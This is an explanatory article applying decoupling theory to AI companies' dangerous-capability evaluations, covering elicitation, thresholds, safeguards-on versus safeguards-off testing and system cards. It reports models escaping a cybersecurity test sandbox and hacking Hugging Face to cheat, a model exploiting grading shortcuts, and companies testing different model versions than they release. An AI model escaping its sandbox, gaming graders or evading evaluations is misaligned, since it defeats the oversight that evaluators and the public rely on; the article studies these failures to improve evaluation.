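# Decoupling between published dangerous-capability evaluations and the engineering behind them

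## What decoupling means and what dangerous-capability evaluations are for

Decoupling is a term from organizational sociology for a lasting gap between an organization's formal, visible structures and its working practice or results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical infrastructure. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests and publish results when they release a model. Lawmakers, customers and journalists who read the results mostly see a score and a conclusion, not the work that produced them, so they cannot easily tell how well the published account matches that work.

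### Why organizations keep structures that do not steer their work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations keep elaborating their formal structure if it does not steer their day-to-day work. They used "formal structure" to mean an organization's chart of departments and positions, and the goals and policies that tie them together. The standard explanation, which went back to Max Weber, was that formal structure spread because it coordinates complicated work well. Yet field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, that managers left decisions unimplemented, and that inspection was too vague to coordinate much.

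Their answer depends on legitimacy, the belief of outsiders that an organization acts properly, which brings it trust, resources and freedom to operate. Societies develop shared ideas of what a competent organization must have, such as a safety department or a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths because people assume they are the rational way to reach some goal without checking whether they work, though a myth in this sense may be true. An organization gains legitimacy by adopting what is expected and looks negligent if it doesn't. For instance, organizations need No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

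Another of Meyer and Rowan's examples is closer to a technical report. Firms commission econometric analyses that, they remarked, perhaps no one reads, understands or believes. The analyses still reassure investors and customers about the firm's plans. If a plan fails, managers can cite the analysis as proof that they acted prudently.

The gap between structure and work opens because the structures outsiders expect conflict with the work itself. Rules from outside are general, so a mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Different outsiders also expect incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to resolve these conflicts and found a drawback in each. An organization can refuse the expected structure, but then it loses the support that comes with it. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from the outside, but only until people notice that it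 cannot cope. It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, but this destroys the legitimacy it wanted. Or it can promise reform, but this concedes that the present structure is not valid.

Decoupling is the stable solution. The organization keeps its formal structure, lets the work diverge from it, and avoids occasions on which someone would compare the two. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals are defined by categories of activity rather than results, so hospitals, Meyer and Rowan wrote, "treat, not cure, patients". Data on technical performance disappear from view. Inspection continues because outsiders also expect it, but it becomes ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and more certain than checking.

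Some organizations are more prone to decoupling than others. Where customers can easily judge the output, they gain the right to inspect it, and success often depends on efficiency. Where the technology is ambiguous and the output is hard to appraise, as Meyer and Rowan say of schools and research and development units, organizations have to rely on confidence instead. For example, a buyer or a government can inspect a car and condemn it, but can't discredit a high school graduate as easily.

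An AI company arguably belongs at both ends of this scale. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but has no practical way to find out whether it would help a stranger grow a pathogen, and must rely on the company's account. On Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, one would expect the company to control its commercial product tightly, and should check whether it controls the accompanying safety claims more loosely.

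### Two kinds of gap, and how a gap closes

Research after 1977 concentrated on policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization publicly adopts a rule but carries it out only in part or not at all. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that this focus hid a second form, means-ends decoupling, which had become more prevalent. In this form, the organization carries out the rule faithfully, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose.

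If the cooks in a restaurant tick every box on the cleaning checklist on Friday afternoon without having cleaned anything, policy and practice are decoupled. In the means-ends form of decoupling, the cooks do every item every night, but the food is still unsafe because the list covers floors and counters while the danger to diners is a refrigerator that runs warm.

Recoupling happens when a practice that was only for show starts to govern real work. In the kitchen where cooks ticked off the checklist on Fridays, a new head chef begins to read it each night and sends cooks back to do whatever they skipped. Within a month, the cooks plan closing time around the checklist, but it still leaves out the refrigerator. This kind of recoupling closes a policy-practice gap but can leave a means-ends gap unchanged.

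Practice can also match policy only briefly, while an observer is in the room. Duncan and Everitt, in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied school principals carrying out state-mandated teacher evaluations. The principals often allowed, and sometimes helped, teachers to put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal observation, a lesson that followed district policy but differed from their everyday teaching. An observer could record such a lesson accurately and still learn little about how the teacher usually taught.

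Bromley and Powell connected the rise of the means-ends form to growing demands for accountability and transparency. Under such pressure organizations do more of what they say they do, and the problem becomes whether doing it helps. They named three consequences of monitoring activities whose link to the goal is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the core goals. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) found both forms among San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits that had taken up strategic planning, and gave financial audits as a further case. The audits take place, but organizations set up special units to handle them, and an audit can stay inside its unit, only loosely related to the organization's main business. The existence of an evaluation team at an AI company doesn't by itself show whether the team is a buffer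 of this kind or the place where the company finds out what it has built.

When Bromley and colleagues cite recycling programmes as a means-ends case, the end is the organization's core goal, to which recycling may contribute little. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the end that matters is the test's own purpose, which is to notice a dangerous model in time to do something about it, regardless of whether the test also helps the company's business.

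### What the tests are for

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of that purpose in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training, deployment and security. They also expected evaluations to keep policymakers and other outsiders informed. The same test therefore informs the company's decisions, for which the most useful result may be an unwelcome one, and gives outsiders grounds for trust. That trust makes the test a source of legitimacy in Meyer and Rowan's sense. A test could keep providing legitimacy long after it had stopped informing any decision, and outsiders might find the change hard to notice.

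Companies tie the tests to decisions through safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous ability to protections. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, with its Preparedness Framework. By then, governments had begun to turn the practice into rules. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act are asked to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. Policy-practice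 decoupling occurs when a company writes and publishes a framework but neglects to implement and comply with it.

### From threat model to system card

The intended sequence begins with a threat model, a plausible pathway by which an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. METR found that the three most common in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A usable threat model is more specific than these categories. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the person or group attempting it, what that group already has, and which bottleneck the AI model would remove. They should also name the obstacles that remain. For example, someone who gets a good explanation of uranium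 enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges. For biology, the threat model might concern someone with basic scientific training who wants to produce a known virus and gets stuck when laboratory steps fail.

Evaluators next run a test, which must stand in for the real task because nobody can let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps. They may compare the model's answers to hard laboratory questions with those of experts, or give the model part of the work to do by itself. They may also run an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it.

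The choice of stand-in can decide the impression a reader gets. CSIS reports that in one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and researchers found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. The results are compatible, since writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. But a company that ran only the second test might feel reassured when the first would have given it reason for alarm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets a minimum standard that it should be easy to understand how a test's difficulty relates to the level of ability that would trigger concern.

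Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. It matters because performance varies a great deal with all of these, as well as with the time allowed and the skill of the user. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single try will therefore succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Evaluators could report either figure truthfully. Which one is relevant depends on the threat model. An attacker who can check each result quickly gets many more tries than one who must grow a culture for two weeks to learn whether the advice was good.

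A test score can understate a model's ability if elicitation is weak, or overstate it through contamination, when the model has seen the answers during training. Cheating can also raise a score. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run is a poor measure of performance on the exercises OpenAI had set, though the break-in was strong evidence of the ability they were supposed to measure. A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability.

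Evaluators then compare the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger protections. In the frameworks METR reviewed in December 2025, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningfully helping a novice create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic set a comparable threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. These definitions describe real-world effects and don't include test scores, so someone has to judge whether a given result amounts to significant help. A conclusion that the model is below the threshold is called a rule-out.

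A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour. Examples are filters that block answers about dangerous pathogens, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company then decides whether to release the model. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison stated conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. Finally, the company publishes a report on the model's tests and safeguards, called a system card, model card or model report. At any point, an outside organization, known as a third-party evaluator, may test the model or review the company's safety claims.

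This order resembles the ordinary risk management that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*: set criteria, identify risks, analyse them, judge them against the criteria, and reduce those that are too high. They also observe that developers have adopted model and system cards unevenly, and that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. The full sequence is therefore an ideal that companies follow to different degrees.

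### Where the chain can come apart

The engineering behind an evaluation is every part of this chain that readers of the published report do not see. It may include the prompts that failed, the number of attempts, the runs that staff discarded, and the meeting where someone decided whether a score was alarming. Both kinds of decoupling can occur at each step. The cases below are hypothetical.

| Step | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling |
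|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The company promises to study a threat and assigns nobody to it | Staff study in depth a route to harm that real attackers would not take |
| Test | Staff skip a test that the framework requires | Staff run the test in full, but it covers textbook knowledge and the real bottleneck is laboratory skill |
| Elicitation | The framework promises full effort, and the team gets two days with default prompts | The team exhausts the methods it knows, and users find better ones within weeks of release |
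| Score and threshold | Managers move the cut-off after they see the result | The cut-off stays fixed, but nobody knows what it implies about harm |
| Safeguards | The company announces a filter that covers only some of its products | The filter works as described, and determined users get round it |
| Release decision | Executives fix the launch date and ignore the results | Executives wait for the results, though no possible result would have changed the launch |
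| System card | The card presents tests of an earlier version as tests of the released model | The card is accurate, and no reader can judge the risk from it |

The elicitation row is the hardest to apply. A promise to bring out a model's full ability has no natural stopping point, so a team that stops after a week may have broken the promise or kept it with imperfect methods. Only someone who knew what the team had tried, and what else it could have tried, could tell which. Five of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained no commitment on elicitation, and without such a commitment there is no policy for a company's practice to decouple from. A company can therefore close a policy-practice gap by promising less, which does not improve safety.

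The problems in the two columns need different fixes. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that persist because scientists have not agreed on a method from those that persist because organizations fail to apply an agreed method. The second group corresponds roughly to the policy-practice column, where enforcement could help. Much of the means-ends column belongs with the first group, and stricter enforcement there would make organizations follow a test more faithfully even though it does not work.

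Secrecy by itself is also not decoupling. A company has good reason to withhold test questions that could teach someone to make a weapon, and CSIS asks for enough disclosure to allow an audit without publishing them. The unseen work may even be better than the published account of it. Means-ends decoupling can occur without any secrecy, as when a card describes an uninformative test with complete candour.

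Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence on which decoupled organizations run is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without coordinating across the company, the decoupling could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. In an AI company, an unplanned gap could arise if testers record their doubts, an editor shortens the write-up, and an executive reads only the summary, even if all of them are sincere. A gap therefore does not prove deceit, and the evident sincerity of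 a company's safety staff is only weak evidence that no gap exists.

Whether decoupling describes AI companies still has to be examined. Writers on corporate AI oversight have begun to borrow the concept, as in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), but a theory of why gaps arise is not evidence that one exists at a particular company or step. Meyer and Rowan held that every organization has to manage real work as well as appearances, and the balance may differ between a company's biology tests and its cybersecurity tests. AI companies also have a reason to test accurately that school districts lack, because a model could attack the company's own systems. By one timeline that CSIS cites, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised OpenAI.

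## How researchers tell ceremonial practices from working ones

Almost any organization can be accused of decoupling, because none does everything it announces. To test the idea, researchers needed a promise specific enough to check and a record of what happened afterwards. They found both in corporate finance and environmental management, and much of their method also applies to AI evaluations.

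### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not make

A share buyback programme is a board-approved plan for a company to buy its own stock. Investors usually welcome the announcement, because it suggests that managers expect the shares to rise and would rather return spare cash than waste it. The plan limits how many shares the company may buy but sets no dates, and the company does not have to buy any.

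*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured decoupling at 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 stock buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. For each of the five years after adoption, it divided the number of shares a company bought by the number available for purchase under the plan that year. The average was 9%. A company that bought all the shares in its plan, spread evenly over the five years, would have scored at least 20% every year.

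A company may leave a stock buyback plan unfinished because it ran short of money, so a low completion rate doesn't show that the plan was ceremonial. Westphal and Zajac asked which companies failed to buy back their stock. They reasoned that chief executives like to keep control of cash, so plans should go unfulfilled more often where the chief executive dominates the board. They built an index of that dominance from the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the proportion of directors who joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. With cash flow, debt, size and stock returns held constant, companies with more dominant chief executives bought back less stock. So did companies whose directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left their plans unfulfilled.

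The pattern fits the theory, but the effect of dominance was small. A one-point rise on the index (roughly one standard deviation) was associated with 0.4 percentage points less buying per year, compared with the average of nine. The study is better evidence that power and imitation contribute to decoupling than that they explain most of it.

In an earlier study of over 400 corporations, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) looked at long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. A company's stock price could rise when it adopted such a plan, even if it never put the plan into effect. This symbolic adoption also deterred reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control, so the unused plan did harm by taking the place of a real one.

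Some companies that announce a buyback and don't complete it may have intended to. The University of Illinois News Bureau described a study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, in which firms showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. A distressed firm may have announced a buyback only to lift its share price, or it may have planned to buy the shares and then run out of cash.

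In January 2004 the American securities regulator began to require companies to disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought back. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed the 365 buyback programmes announced that year. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, companies had on average completed 80.3% of a programme after 20 months, compared with 62.6% in studies from before the rule. The share of companies that finished their programmes rose from 41% to 60%. Market conditions may account for part of the rise, since the comparison is only between earlier and later years. Some companies may also have stopped announcing buybacks they did not intend to make, which would also raise completion rates.

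The older completion rate of 62.6% is far higher than one would expect from Westphal and Zajac's 9% a year. The two figures come from different samples, periods and formulas, and the size of the gap researchers measure evidently depends a good deal on these choices.

### Factories with an environmental certificate

Most organizational promises are harder to check than buybacks, which can be counted. They resemble ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, under which a factory writes down its policy, objectives and procedures and an outside auditor certifies that it follows them. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine Canadian plants that had held the certificate for some time. He and his team interviewed 82 people, including 30 ordinary employees, and compared their claims with each plant's own pollution data.

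Data from two plants contradicted what staff said in interviews about the standard's benefits. Managers at a bus factory credited the standard with reducing spills, waste and energy use, but the data showed that these had fallen because the factory was less busy during an economic slump. At an aluminium plant, every environmental specialist believed that certification had reduced the plant's impact, but its emissions of fluorides, dust and certain hydrocarbons per tonne of metal had risen since certification, after falling in the years before. Nobody at the plant could explain the contradiction.

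Boiral also asked what staff did between audits. Many consulted the documentation only when an audit was coming, and he compared them to students reviewing their notes before a final exam. About 80% of the people he interviewed could not even outline their plant's environmental policy. An employee at a paper mill admitted that workers hid a spill if nobody had seen it, because reporting it meant paperwork.

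He classed six of the nine plants as cases of ritual or decoupled adoption. In the other three, staff used the system in their daily work, but even there he could not trace a clear improvement in the main pollution figures to the certificate. A magnesium plant had cut its main discharges into water by about 98% in ten years, but the programme behind the cut began long before ISO 14001 existed, so certification did not cause the good practice it recorded. The study covered only nine plants and no uncertified ones, so it cannot show how common each pattern is. The cases do show why a researcher needs figures from before certification as well as after it, since an existing trend will otherwise look like an effect of the certificate.

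In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such commitments become real by following American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

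Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that firms in China with the same certificate could do very different amounts of work to comply with it. The firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected and what they were capable of.

### When strict compliance defeats the purpose

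Frank Wijen argued in 2014 that closer monitoring can make matters worse in some fields. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, summarize his claim that means-ends decoupling is likely in highly opaque fields even when, and particularly when, organizations comply in substance.

In an opaque field, the argument goes, outsiders can't tell whether an organization has achieved its goal, so they have to check whether it followed the rules. Rules that outsiders can check need to be specific and uniform. But the right action in such a field varies with circumstances and changes as people learn, so a specific rule will sometimes prescribe the wrong one. Staff can correct for this if they are free to depart from the rule, but strict enforcement takes that freedom away.

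A regulation might require every AI company to put the same 200 biology questions to each new model, with the same prompts. The fixed procedure would make models comparable and stop managers from choosing an easier test. An evaluator might then notice that the latest model can diagnose a failed laboratory culture from a photograph. None of the 200 questions involves a photograph, and the evaluator's time is already committed to the required test. The company would pass an accurate audit of its compliance without having investigated this ability.

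Discretion is still risky, because an evaluator who is free to depart from the procedure to investigate a new danger can also depart from it to avoid finding one. The case for flexibility is strongest when evaluators would gain, or at least lose nothing, by discovering a problem.

When outsiders can see a practice for themselves, an organization can't easily say one thing and do another. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, proposed that organizations may avoid formal policies supporting such practices, because a written policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to change or abandon. His data covered community policing at law enforcement agencies across the United States. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have formal policies on them, but the link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. He found no support for a further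 prediction that powerful stakeholders could push agencies to write policies faster as the practices became common.

A company whose safety framework contains no commitment on elicitation may do little of it, or may do a lot but want to stay free to do less. Anyone who grades companies only on their published frameworks would treat both cases the same.

### Ethics work inside technology companies

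Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the concept of decoupling to technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible-AI programmes, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events in the field. They mainly studied fairness and similar harms, so the study is evidence about how these companies treat internal critics, and only indirectly about tests for dangerous capabilities.

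Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but trouble arose when the staff's advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled time and money, senior leaders set launch deadlines, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a major change would be expensive. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would let the ethics team interfere with a launch. The staff usually could not require changes, so they relied on persuasion, and some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about product quality.

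The burden of proof also fell on those who wanted to restrain harmful features. An intern at a company whose business depended on user engagement described his team's job as finding evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that concrete, and without it the company carried on as before. Reorganizations made the work harder, and the intern had three bosses in three months.

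Ali and colleagues also ran a simple check of whether the programmes reached the people who build products. They contacted ten product managers at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample was tiny and came from the researchers' personal networks, but the question is worth asking about any safety function.

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for interviews, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure. The researchers, unlike Boiral, had no record of outcomes to compare with what people told them. A few interviewees described more substantial reviews, with mandatory impact assessments at the start of development and committee approval for sensitive products. Outsiders with access could establish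 whether a company's capability tests resemble these early, mandatory reviews or the late, advisory ones.

### Four questions to ask of an evaluation

The studies suggest four questions that turn a suspicion of decoupling into something a researcher can check.

**Was the threshold fixed before the result?** Westphal and Zajac could measure shortfalls because each buyback plan named a number of shares in advance. An evaluation team can likewise write down what score would count as alarming before it runs a test. A team that sees a score of 62% first can always decide that the threshold was 70%. The best evidence is a dated document held by someone outside the team, with a log of later changes. A late change may be justified, for example if some test questions turn out to be faulty. A researcher then needs to find out whether the team looks for faulty questions just as hard when the score is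 reassuring.

**Could any result have changed the decision?** A test bears on a release only if

P(release | alarming result) < P(release | reassuring result).

If a company is as likely to release a model after a bad test result as after a good one, it would have made the same choice without the test. The same comparison works for other decisions, such as whether to add safeguards. A company that has released every model it tested may have ignored the results, or its models may all have been safe. It is more useful to know whether the results arrived early enough to act on, whether someone had the authority to delay the launch, and what happened the last time a result was bad.

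**Are unwelcome results published?** A result is unwelcome if it delays a product, requires expensive protections or embarrasses the company. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of missing the danger. If the company publishes all five results, all five will be reassuring only about 0.2% of the time. If it publishes only the reassuring ones, it will have at least one to publish 83% of the time. Readers can't tell which policy a company follows unless they can compare the list of tests the team planned with the list it reported.

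One test is whether an outsider can trace a claim to the work behind it. For a claim in a system card, the outsider must be able to trace the conclusion to the score, the score to the individual runs, and the runs to the exact model version and prompts. Boiral could correct the aluminium plant's specialists only because he had the emissions data. The outsider could be an inspector bound by confidentiality rather than a member of the public. The buyback disclosure rule suggests that making claims traceable may also change what companies do.

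A company could pass on all four counts and still have a means-ends problem. Detecting that problem requires separate evidence on whether test scores predict real-world outcomes.

### Immature science, secrecy and error

A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to look further, since at least three innocent explanations could produce it.

A team may leave a threshold vague because the science of evaluation is immature and nobody knows what score corresponds to a serious increase in risk. If so, university and government researchers with no product to sell should have the same difficulty, the company's internal documents should contain the same doubts as its published report, and its practice should improve when a better method appears. Decoupling becomes the better explanation if the company knew of a better method and had the resources to use it but kept the weaker one, or if its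 staff were much less confident in private than in the system card. Both explanations can be true at once. Meyer and Rowan argue that ambiguous technology lets a gap between display and work survive, so immature science may be a cause of decoupling as well as a rival explanation.

Legitimate secrecy is harder to separate from decoupling, because both lead a company to keep outsiders away. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer from the original theory that organizations that decouple will avoid scrutiny or try to control it. Fear of misuse can explain why a company hides its test questions, but hardly why it hides how many attempts the model had, which version the team tested or how many planned tests it skipped. A company motivated by that fear should decide what to withhold by how dangerous the information is, and should withhold hazardous details even when they would make it look good. An inspection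 by someone with security clearance and no stake in the outcome can also help. If the inspector finds that the work matches the published claims, legitimate secrecy explains the missing detail. Refusing even this inspector weakens the company's explanation, though it may still have commercial secrets to protect.

Ordinary error should leave a different pattern. People copy the wrong number into a table, test an outdated version of a model or forget to update a paragraph. Westphal and Zajac faced a similar objection, that a company might have abandoned a buyback because of a surprise lawsuit or a price war. They replied that such events happen but are unlikely to correlate with the chief executive's power over the board across hundreds of firms. The comparable test for evaluations is whether the errors consistently favor the company, since honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look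 more dangerous than it is. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely and independent, the chance of eight in a row favoring the company would be 1 in 256.

This count can be skewed, because critics search harder for flattering errors and a company is likely to catch the unflattering ones before publication. The company's habit matters in itself, since staff who recheck every alarming score and accept every reassuring one will produce a one-sided record without anyone intending to mislead. How the company responds to a discovered error is also informative, because decoupling is by definition a lasting gap. An error that the company corrects promptly and publicly, to its own disadvantage, does not qualify, but the same error in three successive system cards starts to look like a practice.

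Westphal and Zajac could look for such patterns across 412 companies. The AI companies with published frameworks are far too few for the same kind of statistics. A researcher would have to count cases across a single company's many tests and releases, or do as Boiral did and compare what people say with the records in a few places.

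## How the tests are run and what reports disclose about them

A dangerous-capability score depends on which version of the model evaluators test, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it gets, how many attempts it has, how long it can work and who grades the result. Some of these choices have changed scores by more than the difference between one model and its successor, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell how much of it is due to the model.

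### Attempts, tools and budget

Repeated attempts can turn a low score into a high one. A model that solves a task 20% of the time on a single try has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

This calculation applies to a single task, and using it on an average over many tasks can overstate the gain. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and on each try a model has a 40% chance of solving each of the first five and no chance of solving the others. Its average is again 20%. After ten tries at each task, it will almost certainly have solved the first five and none of the rest, so its score rises to about 50%, not the 89% given by the calculation. A reader needs either results for each task or a score that the company measured with repeated attempts to know the effect of extra attempts.

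Allowing several attempts per task instead of one can raise a score substantially. By 2025, Google DeepMind had reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic were also counting single attempts on their AI research tasks in 2025, although Anthropic had earlier planned to give its models ten. For AI research, several attempts are arguably closer to real conditions, because someone who automates experiments can run many versions and keep the best.

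Two evaluators can also get very different scores from the same model. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. The model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21, and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. This gap of 0.30 between evaluators was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic correctly warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but readers still could not tell which evaluator's score was closer to what Sonnet 3.7 could do.

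One likely source of such differences is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake. In its own cybersecurity exercises, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant parts during a long task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. When the institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as performance at that budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

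The same guide proposes reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If each independent try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $20 a try and a 2% success rate, a success costs $1,000 on average. An attacker with modest funds could afford that, provided they could tell which try had worked, so the 2% rate is less reassuring than it looks on its own.

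Evaluators who want to compare models should hold the harness and budget fixed, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. To claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they need the strongest set-up that a capable user could plausibly build. For such claims, OpenAI regards avoidable weakness in elicitation as a measurement failure. A company that uses scores from a fixed comparison to rule out a dangerous ability is therefore using a sound test for the wrong purpose, which is a small example of means-ends decoupling.

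Good elicitation takes time, and evaluators often have little of it. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to have. They also shared limited connections to the model with other testers and quickly hit usage caps.

Closer examination can lower a score as well as raise it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the intended work in some of the successful runs. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An automatic grader would have credited them all, so the choice of grader changed the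 estimate by about a factor of two.

### Versions and safeguards

In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers, and it briefly ranked second. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares the case to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road. Meta had an interest in a high score on LMArena, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation a low score looks better, and a company could get one by testing an early version of a model and then continuing to train it.

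Safeguards create a similar problem even when the right version is tested. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a question about pathogens that it could answer well. The low score then measures the refusal and is weak evidence of what a user could get by circumventing the safeguards or stealing the model's weights. Testing with safeguards off measures the underlying ability, but not whether the safeguards work.

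*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies need to report both kinds of test, and tried a version of the comparison on public models. The researchers first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Both models answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. The models had similar knowledge but very different safeguards, and either test alone would have shown only one of these facts. The first test was only a proxy for testing the models without safeguards, since the researchers had no access to such versions.

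They also found that companies differed in what they reported. OpenAI published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. These models are old, but the vague term is still a problem because a company can switch off some protections and leave others on. In July 2026 Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its models ran without the filters and monitoring that it adds to public products. The models still had their safety training, which can also make them refuse tasks. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training too. "Without safeguards" could describe either set-up, so readers need to know which one the company used and how many tasks the model refused.

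### Gemini Deep Think

In February 2026 there was a dispute over whether Google could apply the results for one model to a later one. Google had published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025. In December it introduced Deep Think for Gemini 3, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and on 12 February it released a new version of the mode. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called this a "major upgrade" and gave scores in mathematics, coding and science, but no results from dangerous-capability evaluations.

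The upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Writing for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, Gallagher compared this score with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The December version of Deep Think is a fairer baseline. It scored 45.1% with code execution (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*), so the score still nearly doubled in ten weeks. Solving puzzles is not a dangerous ability, but Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

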